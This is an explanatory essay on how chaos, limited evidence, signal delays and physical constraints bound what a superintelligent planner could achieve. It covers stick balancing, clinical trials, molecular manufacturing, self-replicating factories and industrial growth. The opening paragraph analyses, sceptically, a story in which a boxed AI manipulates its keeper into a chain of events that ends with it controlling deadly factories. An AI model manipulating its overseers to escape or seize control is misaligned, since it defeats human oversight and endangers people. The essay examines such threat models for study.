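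AI Impacts makes a stronger case against stories in which an AI confined to a box says one odd thing to its keeper. The remark changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. Chaos would almost certainly break such a chain. Even if it had only 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of going as planned, the whole chain would succeed only 12% of the time.

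But an agent can usually do better than a chain like this by checking the result of each step before it takes the next, so it doesn't have to predict which steps will fail. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan works 82% of the time.

### Controlling what nobody can forecast

Heninger's own example, pinball, shows why a limit on prediction doesn't have to limit skill. He points out that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic. One critic says the best players can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue. The twelve-bounce limit hardly affects their scores, because they almost never need to know where a ball will go after twelve bounces.

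Heninger argued that an agent cannot do consistently well by planning if it cannot predict what will happen. His critics replied that the agent needs to predict only the consequences that matter to its plan, and can often choose a plan where those are easy to predict.

Feedback can also replace a long forecast with many short ones. A one-metre broomstick standing on its end is unstable rather than chaotic, but its tilt also grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.18 seconds. If it starts a tenth of a degree from upright, it will be 30 degrees over in less than two seconds. To make it stay up for ten seconds untouched, a person would have to set it upright to within about a thousand-trillionth of a degree. But if she balances it on her palm and keeps correcting the tilt, she can hold it up for minutes, because she only has to predict its movement a fraction of a second ahead.

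Control theorists have shown that to stabilize a system whose errors grow at the rate λ, a controller needs at least λ / ln 2 bits of information about it per second, or about 5.5 bits per second for the broomstick. The controller needs a steady supply of observations instead of one impossibly precise measurement at the start. This works only if feedback delays are short enough for corrections to arrive in time.

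Some unstable systems can be stabilized without observing them. A pendulum will stand upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained this effect in 1951. The vibration is a blind policy, since it is the same whichever way the pendulum starts to fall. It changes the forces on the pendulum so that the upright position becomes stable.

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann hoped, as Freeman Dyson recalled, that computers would let people predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. Nobody has managed this on a large scale. People can seed clouds to encourage rain, but AI Impacts points out that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust the intervention every day as new uncertainties grew.

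Chaos can reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push can have a large effect. In the pinball example, moving the ball sideways by the width of an atom shifts it by 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. But to choose the right push, the player would have to know the ball's position to within about the width of an atom. Space engineers often have precise enough knowledge to use chaos this way. In the early 1980s, NASA used little fuel to redirect an old spacecraft to a comet, by taking advantage of the sensitive balance between the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun.

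The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen found in 2021 that short-run predictions can be much more valuable than long-run ones if decision-makers can adjust as they go, even when adjusting is expensive. A shopkeeper who orders umbrellas every week needs to know next week's weather much more than next season's. A dam engineer has fewer chances to adjust after pouring the concrete.

An agent that can't adjust its plan later can still choose one that works whatever happens. Suppose a couple is planning an outdoor wedding three months ahead, with a 30% chance of rain. Rain would cost them £5,000, but a £500 tent would prevent the whole loss. Without a tent they would lose £1,500 on average, so they should book one. With a perfect forecast, they would pay for the tent only if it was going to rain, or £150 on average. Their inability to predict the weather therefore costs them £350, not £1,500.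 If there were no tents to hire, knowing the date of the rain would be worth much more, because they could choose another day.

Critics also object that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible, humans could not have built cities, eradicated smallpox or landed on the Moon. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence could do little better would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth exploiting, and chaos theory cannot show that. AI Impacts itself doubts Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's claim that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

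However, this objection doesn't show that the remaining headroom is large. Chaos severely limits how well any planner can do on some tasks. For example, an oracle can't help someone who has to bet today on whether it will rain in London on a certain afternoon in three months, because she has only one decision to make, can't correct it later and can't change the weather.

### A question that every predictor gets wrong

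*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proved that some predictions are impossible even without chaos or randomness. Suppose a planning oracle has a lamp that lights up only when the oracle answers "yes". If it is asked, "Will your lamp be dark after you answer?", either answer will be wrong, because "yes" lights the lamp and "no" leaves it dark.

Wolpert's theorem covers every device that observes, predicts or remembers things in the universe that contains it. For each device, there is at least one yes-or-no question that it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly. More computing power doesn't help, and Wolpert notes that the result would apply even to oracles if they could exist. So Laplace's demon could not predict everything if it were part of the world, even if that world were deterministic.

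In practice, this restricts a planner very little. The theorem guarantees only that there is some question the device can't answer correctly. The lamp question is one example, and a planner doesn't need its answer to find a key or cure a disease. A friend across the room could answer the lamp question correctly by watching what the oracle does.

Predictions that change the outcome are more common in daily life, but there is often one that remains correct after people react to it. Suppose 1,000 drivers would normally use a bridge, but one stays away for every two cars in the published forecast. If the forecast were 1,000 cars, only 500 would come. A forecast of 667 would be right, because about 333 drivers would stay away, leaving about 667.

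## How much evidence and time it takes to learn how the world works

The forecast of 667 cars is right only if one driver stays away for every two cars forecast. A forecaster who doesn't know this rule has to publish some forecasts and count the cars that come. A planning oracle also has to learn unknown rules from evidence.

Suppose a billion possible rules are equally likely, and each observation is the answer to a yes-or-no question. An answer can eliminate at most half of the remaining rules on average, so an ideal reasoner needs about 30 observations. Someone who eliminates only a quarter each time needs 73. Better reasoning can reduce the number of observations from 73 to about 30, but no lower.

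### Solomonoff's error bound

Real rules are not equally likely, and nobody can list them all. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, designed an ideal predictor that starts with the same weights as AIXI. Each environment μ gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ.

Suppose a world without chance produces an endless series of yes-or-no observations, and the predictor always bets on the answer with more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The total starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the weight of the true program, because the true program is never ruled out. The predictor can therefore make at most K(μ) mistakes, or 1,000 if the shortest program for the world is 1,000 bits long, however long the series continues.

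If the world involves chance, the predictor has to get the probabilities right. Let μ(t) be the true probability that observation t is a "yes", given everything before it, and let M(t) be the predictor's estimate. Solomonoff proved that

Σ E[(M(t) − μ(t))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

where the sum runs over all future observations and E is the average over the histories that the world could produce. In words, the length of the shortest program that describes the true environment limits the total prediction error. For a 1,000-bit program the limit is about 347. An estimate that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor can be that far off at most about 35,000 times.

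The bound doesn't limit how long learning takes. Suppose a lamp stays dark for a million nights and then lights up every night. A short program can describe this, so the predictor makes few mistakes, but one of them may come after 2,700 years. A program that predicts what a camera will record also has to describe much more than the laws of nature, including where the camera is and what is in front of it.

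### General relativity from a falling apple

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argued that people extract very little from their evidence. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and over about seven weeks the flickers transmit 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. The people on Earth, who are cleverer than we are, have a decade to think about each picture before the next arrives. They work out that the pictures show objects moving in five-dimensional space. To test their theories, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows of a picture and ask them to predict the other 224. By the fifth picture, they know almost exactly what to expect.

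These people stand for an AI, and the slow senders for the humans who built it. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied that far too many theories fit three frames. He accepted that the first frames would reveal a lot, such as that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple speeds up. But the ground might simply pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall with Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that there is something out of view with more than 10^25 times the apple's mass.

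A longer video would add little. Under Newton's law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre. Over a one-metre fall, this moves the apple only about 50 nanometres further than a constant pull would. If each webcam reading is accurate to a millimetre, reducing the random error to that size would take about 400 million independent readings, and the air would move the apple by far more than 50 nanometres.

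Filming two apples wouldn't reveal their gravitational attraction either. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, the attraction would move each of them by about a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes an apple about seven billion times as hard. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of force in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that an experimenter has to isolate the effect, which a camera pointed at an orchard won't do by accident. He also illustrated his post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

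Some readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that Einstein's equations may be about as simple as Newton's to a mind fluent in curved geometry. They also argued that real apples depend on chemistry, so apples could not grow in a universe with nothing but a constant downward pull. These are good reasons to give relativity a higher prior, but they don't make the frames more informative. If two theories predict the same frames equally well, then by Bayes' rule, seeing those frames doesn't change the odds between the theories.

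Much of the dispute is over what it means to consider a theory. Yudkowsky's claim requires only that relativity be among the theories the AI lists, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could list every short set of equations before it saw anything. titotal takes him to mean that the AI would think theories like relativity likely, and if so, titotal is right that three frames are not enough. Solomonoff's bound doesn't support this stronger claim, because it limits errors in predicting the frames, and a constant gravitational pull predicts them as well as relativity does.

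Even careful experiments can fail to decide between two theories. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, a substance then thought to carry light, and found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether theory by supposing that objects moving through the ether shrink just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity explained the same result differently.

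Yudkowsky's broader point, that people miss much of what their evidence contains, still holds. An AI with internet access would also have a huge amount of evidence that people have already collected, and it could look up relativity.

### Models trained on old books

Einstein had far more evidence than three frames. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI", meaning an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

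*Can AI Achieve an “Einstein-Style” Scientific Breakthrough?* (Zhang, 2026) describes several teams that have since tried versions of this. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model only on text from before 1900. He gave it clues, including Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and the fact that light can knock electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and often imitated the style of old physics books.

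Keeping later knowledge out of these models is hard. Talkie, one of the largest, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that Talkie's makers avoided modern AI tools for reading the scanned pages because such tools can insert present-day facts into old text. The model could still sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, and its makers found that some of their sources were misdated. Later knowledge can also leak in when a model learns to hold a conversation. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a model called GPT-1900 learned this from answers written by modern AI, while the paper's own model used only historical text.

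These failures don't show that there was too little evidence in 1911, because Talkie is tiny by current standards, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Much stronger models know existing physics very well. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that when researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers that physics tests had marked wrong, only 12 contained real physics errors. But those tests have known answers, so they don't measure discovery. A success in the 1911 test would also need careful checking, because someone who gives the model the lift thought experiment has already picked out one of the most useful clues.

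In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models cannot invent new explanations, though they could probably work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. He points out that Einstein had very little experimental evidence that a new theory of gravity was needed. If so, other physicists did not need more evidence to find the theory, and a planning oracle with a 1911 library might well have found it too. The oracle could have checked the theory against Mercury's orbit, which was known to drift by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted.

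An agent can also predict well without finding the underlying law. *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries*, in The Algorithmic Bridge, describes how researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted orbits well, but Zhang reports that it produced a different, wrong law for each planetary system. Such a model may be good enough to forecast familiar orbits, but not to plan a flight to somewhere new.

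### Telling 50% from 52%

An agent can know exactly which possibilities it has to tell apart and still need a lot of evidence. Suppose the usual treatment for an illness cures 50% of patients, and a new one may cure 52%. Researchers assign patients at random to two groups, or arms, and compare the results. They usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a difference when there is one (the power).

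With n patients per arm and cure rates p and q, chance makes the observed difference vary with a standard deviation of

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n].

For the usual significance and power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times this size. Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

For 50% and 52%, this is 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 patients per arm. The required number of patients grows with the inverse square of the difference because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. Detecting a difference half as large requires halving the random error, which takes four times as many patients.

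| New cure rate (usual rate 50%) | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 51% | 39,200 |
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 70% | 91 |

The same statistical limits would apply to a planning oracle. If the new treatment's cure rate is equally likely to be 50% or 52%, seeing whether one treated patient recovers gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about which rate is correct. But if the treatment cured nearly everybody, a few dozen patients would be enough to show it.

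### What better planning can save

Researchers can decide when to stop a trial as results come in, instead of fixing the number of patients in advance. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test for doing this. After every new result, researchers compare how likely the results so far would be if the treatment helped with how likely they would be if it didn't. They stop and conclude that the treatment works once the results are 32 times as likely under a cure rate of 52% as under 50%, or that it doesn't once the results are only about a fifth as likely. With the same error rates as before, the trial needs an average of about 6,100 patients per arm if the treatment works and 3,600 if it doesn't.

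Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other stopping rule with error rates as low needs fewer observations of the same kind, on average, in either case. Even a planning oracle couldn't improve on the rule, so it would need better observations to manage with fewer patients. For example, if it knew for certain that the usual treatment cures 50% of these patients, it could give everyone the new treatment. A trial of fixed size would then need about 4,900 people in total instead of 19,600. Researchers rarely trust cure rates from earlier patients, because the new patients may be healthier or get better care.

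Better measurements can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and patients' readings vary with a standard deviation of 15. A simple comparison of final readings needs about 880 people per arm. If each patient's first reading has a correlation of 0.7 with the last, researchers can subtract the variation it predicts and need only about 450 per arm.

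Good experimental design can get more information from each test. Suppose one of 1,024 bottles is contaminated, and a test can detect a single contaminated drop in a mixture. An experimenter numbers the bottles in binary, using ten digits. For each digit, she mixes drops from all the bottles that have a 1 in that position and tests the mixture. The ten results give the binary digits of the contaminated bottle's number. She could also find the bottle by repeatedly testing a mixture from half of the remaining bottles, but she would have to wait for each result before starting the next test. If each test takes a week, that method takes ten weeks, while the first takes one because all ten tests can run at the same time.

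Mayer (2022), in *[Exploratory] What does it mean that an experiment is high bit?*, adds that experimenters often record much less than an experiment could reveal. Someone who records only whether a drug worked gets at most one bit per patient, but researchers may later use stored blood samples to answer questions nobody has thought of yet.

Trials can also share a comparison group. Five separate trials of new treatments, each with two arms of 9,800 patients, would need 98,000 people. With one shared comparison group, they would need 58,800, though researchers may want some more to allow for the extra chances of a false positive.

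Another way to save time is to measure a *surrogate outcome*, an early change that is supposed to predict the result that matters. That prediction can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. Two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. When researchers finally tested them against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A planning oracle would weigh this risk correctly given what its owner knew, but it couldn't be sure that a surrogate was reliable until someone had checked it against the real outcome.

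### What robots can speed up

In an autonomous laboratory, an AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out, and the robots can run many at once. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on one directed by GPT-5. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein in liquid extracted from cells, a method that doesn't require keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 proposed recipes, software checked that the robots could make them, and the robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each recipe produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch of recipes.

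In six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, and the best one made the protein for 40% less than the previous best method. People still had to handle supplies and help improve the procedures, and the result covers only one protein. If each reaction took four hours, running 36,000 of them one at a time would have taken more than 16 years. Robots made it possible to run thousands side by side, but each new round still had to wait for the results of the previous one.

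Some medical trials are fast for the same reason. Britain's RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and tested several treatments for COVID-19 in many hospitals at once. By June it had found that the steroid dexamethasone saves lives. Of the patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who received only the usual care. The researchers needed thousands of patients to detect such a small difference, but they had to wait only 28 days for each patient's result.

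### Processes that must run their course

A trial that measures ten-year survival takes at least ten years, even if 19,600 people join on the first day. Stopping the trial early doesn't reduce the number of participants much, because everyone may have joined before the first results arrive.

Enrolling more patients can sometimes shorten a trial. If 1% of people die each year, following 100,000 people for one year gives about as many deaths as following 10,000 for ten. If a drug lowers the risk of death by the same proportion from the first day onward, the short trial measures the drug's effect just as well. But if the drug takes five years to work, or causes cancer after eight, the short trial will miss that however many people take part.

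An agent may not have to wait for a long experiment if nature or other people have already run a similar one. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues studied people with gene variants that lower cholesterol. Among the Black participants, carriers had 28% less of the harmful kind of cholesterol and an 88% lower risk of heart disease over 15 years. The carriers had lived with low cholesterol since birth, so their records provided evidence about its long-term effects that a new drug trial would have needed decades to collect. A planning oracle would find all such evidence in its data, which could save a great deal of time.

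Research on ageing is much harder to speed up. A direct test of dr_s's gene therapy, which might keep people young until 300, would take about three centuries. Researchers could instead try it in mice, which live for two or three years, or measure chemical changes in human DNA that track age. Both tests would be indirect, and a treatment that helps mice may fail in people. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing.

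But people don't need proof that a therapy works for 300 years before they use it. If ten years of evidence suggested that it was safe and slowed ageing, many 70-year-olds would reasonably take it, and their doctors could watch for problems and adjust the treatment. The best policy may well be to act on incomplete evidence and keep learning, as long as mistakes can still be corrected.

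## Energy, delay and matter

Doctors can correct a mistake only if the correction reaches the patient in time. Any correction needs a signal, energy and something that can push on matter, and a planning oracle supplies none of these.

### How long a signal takes

No signal can outrun light, which travels about 300,000 kilometres per second in empty space and about 200,000 in an optical fibre. These are roughly the shortest delays that an agent on Earth can expect:

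| Signal from Earth to | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite side of the Earth, by fibre | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |

When NASA's Perseverance rover reached Mars in February 2021, its descent took about seven minutes, but its radio signals took more than eleven to reach Earth. By the time engineers heard that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes. They had sent it a policy in advance, which its computer followed by comparing pictures of the ground with a stored map and steering towards a safe spot.

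The owner of a planning oracle would also have to send the rover its policy ahead of time. Even if that policy were the best possible, the rover would have to follow it with the sensors, fuel and memory it had on board.

### Balancing a stick with slow reactions

Delay does the most harm when the controlled system is unstable, because errors keep growing until the correction arrives. An error that grows at rate p becomes e^(pT) times as large during a delay of T seconds.

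*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that no controller can avoid this limit. In its example, a person balancing a stick on her palm always sees the stick's position slightly wrong, and her hand responds about 0.3 seconds after her eyes. At some frequency of wobble, the stick's error must be at least e^(pT) times as large as the error in what she sees, where T is the delay and p is the rate at which the stick's lean grows if she doesn't correct it.

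For a uniform stick of length L on a much heavier hand, p is about √(3g/2L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Shorter sticks therefore fall faster.

| Length of stick | Growth rate p (per second) | Least amplification with a 0.3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 m | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 15 cm | 9.9 | 20 |
| 10 cm | 12.1 | 38 |

Leong and Doyle's model puts a stick's weight at a point two-thirds of the way along it, and they measure the stick's length only up to that point. Their one-metre stick is therefore 1.5 metres long in reality. With a real ten-centimetre stick, a one-millimetre error in what the person sees can become a wobble of nearly four centimetres, which makes balancing it practically hopeless.

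The bound holds for every possible way of controlling the stick, so a planning oracle can't beat it. The oracle could remove only the part of the delay that the person spends thinking. Most of the 0.3 seconds comes from vision, and Leong and Doyle consider even 0.2 seconds unrealistically fast for a human. A delay of 0.2 seconds would still leave a factor of 11 for the shortest stick. Faster hardware would help more, since a robot that responds within a hundredth of a second faces a factor of only 1.13.

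A good plan can still make the task easier. If a cap hides the top of a one-metre stick and the person can watch only a point a third of the way up, the minimum amplification rises from 3.2 to about 18. An oracle would tell her to remove the cap and use a longer stick.

Perfect plans could not help an agent on Earth balance a stick on the Moon by remote control. The stick would fall more slowly in the Moon's weaker gravity, but the agent's errors would still grow more than fiftyfold during the 2.6-second signal delay. The agent would need to put the controller on the Moon too.

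### A machine the size of a virus

Short sticks are hard to control because they fall quickly. Very small machines have a different problem, which is that the molecules around them never stop knocking them about. This random jostling is called Brownian motion. In a liquid with viscosity η and temperature T, a sphere of radius r spreads out from its starting point at a rate given by the diffusion constant

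D = kT / (6πηr),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. After t seconds, its typical drift along any one direction is √(2Dt). For a sphere with a radius of 100 nanometres in water at room temperature, D is about 2 × 10⁻¹² square metres per second. It therefore drifts about 2 micrometres in one second, or ten times its own width.

The sphere also turns at random. Its rotational diffusion constant, kT / (8πηr³), is about 160 per second here, so it loses its heading after about 3 milliseconds. If it had a motor and swam at 20 micrometres per second, it would cover only 60 nanometres in that time. A sphere ten times as wide keeps its heading a thousand times as long, because this time grows with the cube of the radius.

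dr_s made the general point that shrinking a machine costs it control. Besides being harder to steer, a smaller machine has less room for sensors, fuel and instructions. A solid ball of DNA with a radius of 100 nanometres would hold about a megabyte, with no space left for anything that could read it.

Bacteria show how much a small machine can do despite this. *E. coli*, which is about two micrometres long, loses its heading within seconds and doesn't know where food is. It compares the concentration of food now with that of a few seconds ago, and swims on for longer if the concentration has risen. This simple rule gets it to the food by a crooked route. Doctors could also steer tiny particles with magnets outside the body, but most of the machine would then be the equipment around the patient.

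A small part jitters much less when a stiff support holds it in place than when it floats. If the support acts like a spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the part's typical jitter is √(kT/stiffness), or about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. That is an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond, so heat alone doesn't rule out building things atom by atom.

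### Drexler, Smalley and molecular manufacturing

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines called assemblers that would build objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought such machines were physically impossible. The two exchanged letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

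Smalley had argued that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat for enough of them to fit around the atoms they had to control. They would also be too sticky to let go of those atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to hold the molecule in the right position. Enzymes also work without fingers, as do ribosomes, which build proteins in cells.

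Smalley then pointed out that enzymes need water, and that nothing in biology can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together in a fixed place, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still thought that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would form "a very, very short list".

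For two decades the experiments supported Smalley. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by titotal, the physicist who disputed the falling-apple story, describes their history. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to build diamond structures this way, with commercial factories planned for 2030. Nearly everyone on the project worked on theory. The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty in Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. The team then moved to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch. titotal judged the diamond research to be "fairly dead".

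In 2026 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, got much further on silicon. Freitas and Merkle co-authored both its papers. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules that stand on three legs and hold up a pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage off, they lowered a flat silicon chip towards one of these molecules in steps of 0.05 nanometres, until the carbon bonded to a spot they had prepared on the chip. When they raised the chip, the carbon usually came away with it.

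This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X and attached further pairs to ones already in place. Two such steps succeeded 92% and 84% of the time. The team did all this in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

How the spot is prepared matters a great deal. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that, on bare silicon, the same kind of molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. They then redesigned the molecule to pull silicon atoms out, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and it did so in all 163 attempts. They made 100 of those attempts at 77 degrees above absolute zero, which is much easier to maintain.

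Smalley was therefore wrong that mechanical pushing would usually cause the wrong reaction, at least for the reactions tried here, but his list is still short. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that there are very many possible designs. That makes it hard to prove that none of them could work, but it doesn't show that any particular design would.

A useful factory would also need far greater reliability and output. With a 93% success rate per step, only about one in 1,400 attempts at a 100-step structure would go perfectly, unless the machine could detect and repair its mistakes. A gram of carbon contains about 2.5 × 10²² pairs of atoms. A single tool placing a million pairs per second, the speed Drexler had in mind, would need about 800 million years to place them all. A million billion tools would need 25 seconds, which is why Drexler wanted factories that could build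 more factories.

Even in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler accepted that atomically precise manufacturing could not build everything. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* quotes him saying that the idea "does not include the concept of a 'universal assembler'". An agent with perfect plans could choose better molecules and avoid years of failed designs, but nobody knows how many of the chemical reactions it would need actually exist.

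### Bacteria that outweigh the Earth

Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes. At that rate, the descendants of one bacterium weighing about a trillionth of a gram would weigh as much as the Earth after 132 doublings, or 44 hours.

The bacteria run out of food long before that. In a litre of nutrient broth, growth slows to a stop at around a trillion bacteria, which weigh about one gram. Reaching that number takes 40 doublings, or about 13 hours. Oxygen also runs short and waste builds up. On a solid surface, a colony soon grows mainly at its edge, because the bacteria in the middle get little food. Its width then increases by about the same amount each hour instead of doubling.

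A doubling time measured in a rich broth shows how quickly growth can start, but little about how far it can go. The same is true of machines that copy themselves. Their growth also depends on how much their surroundings contribute to the copying. Fire, for example, spreads without any stored instructions (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*), but only where there is something to burn.

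The engineer Marcel Golay estimated in 1961 that a machine could assemble a copy of itself from bins of ready-made parts with only about 1,500 bits of instructions, which is less than a page of text. Most of the information is in the parts, which someone has to make.

### A machine shop that copies itself

Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a device of this sort in detail. The Autofac is a metal shed about a metre across that contains small machine tools and a robot. An AI in a distant data centre runs it. Its owner supplies 60 kilograms of steel and other parts, and in about five weeks it builds a second Autofac.

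Feynman derived the five weeks from the time a human machinist would need to build a complete machine shop, which he put at a year. Tools at one-fifth of the usual size finish each part five times as fast. A robot that never rests gets four times as much done, but Feynman assumed that it would be clumsy and take twice as long over each job. That gives

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year.

If Autofacs doubled in number ten times a year, one would become about a thousand after a year and about a billion after three. Feynman suggested putting them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which has iron ore, wind and plenty of empty land.

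The Autofacs could in time make their own steel and windmills, but each would still need a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics and other parts it can't make. People would have to supply half a billion of these packs in the last five weeks alone. The world makes about 120 million smartphones in five weeks. A billion Autofacs would also draw 3 terawatts of power, close to the world's average electricity consumption today.

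One commenter thought that Feynman had badly underestimated the work that goes into the starter packs, which are a small part of the weight but a large part of the value and effort. Another saw little reason to build a self-sufficient shed in a place like Shenzhen, where nearby factories already supply every part. Feynman agreed that the project would take many years. The five-week doubling time seems plausible to me as a target for metalworking, but it doesn't apply to an industry that also has to make its own chips.

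### How fast automated industry could double

To estimate that, one has to count everything industries buy from each other. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. In a year, one machine can either make three tonnes of steel or assemble 1.5 new machines, each of which needs a tonne of steel. If one of three machines makes steel and the other two assemble machines, the economy gains three machines in a year and doubles in size. But if every machine needs a human operator and there are only three operators, the new machines stand idle.

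Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government data on 402 industries to calculate how fast physical output could grow. He assumed that AI and robots could do all the work, that production methods stayed as they were in 2017, and that the economy put all its output into growth. Under these assumptions, physical output doubles about once a year.

Building things takes time, however, and growth slows if new factories can't contribute until they are finished. If output would double every year without any delay, and each factory takes L years to build, the growth rate r solves

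r = 0.69 × e^(−rL).

A one-year delay raises the doubling time from 12 months to about 19, and a two-year delay raises it to 24 months. This is only a rough sketch, but it agrees with Binder's more detailed estimate, which includes construction delays and is well under two years.

The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few tools for making them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year.

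Economists often say that lasting growth needs new ideas, but Binder replies that this is true only while nobody can manufacture workers. He also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow about twentyfold before it ran out of people. Both arguments are reasonable, but they depend on robots being able to do nearly everything else. The tables show what industries bought from each other in 2017, but not whether a robot could do the work of a particular electrician or miner.

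Some estimates of the doubling time are much shorter. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research group Forethought discuss the case for doubling every week and the natural resources that would limit it. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines build with atomic precision. The last phase depends on the technology that Drexler and Smalley argued about.

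Growth this fast couldn't continue for long on Earth. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. Power use could double 13 times before exceeding that sunlight, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year or three months at one a week.

### Robots in 2026

Actual robot production shows which limits matter first. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production had been growing:

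| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoids is a poor guide to the future, because it starts from a few hundred robots and most buyers still bought them for research or marketing. Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that a child-sized humanoid costs about $13,500. If a $30,000 robot could work around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

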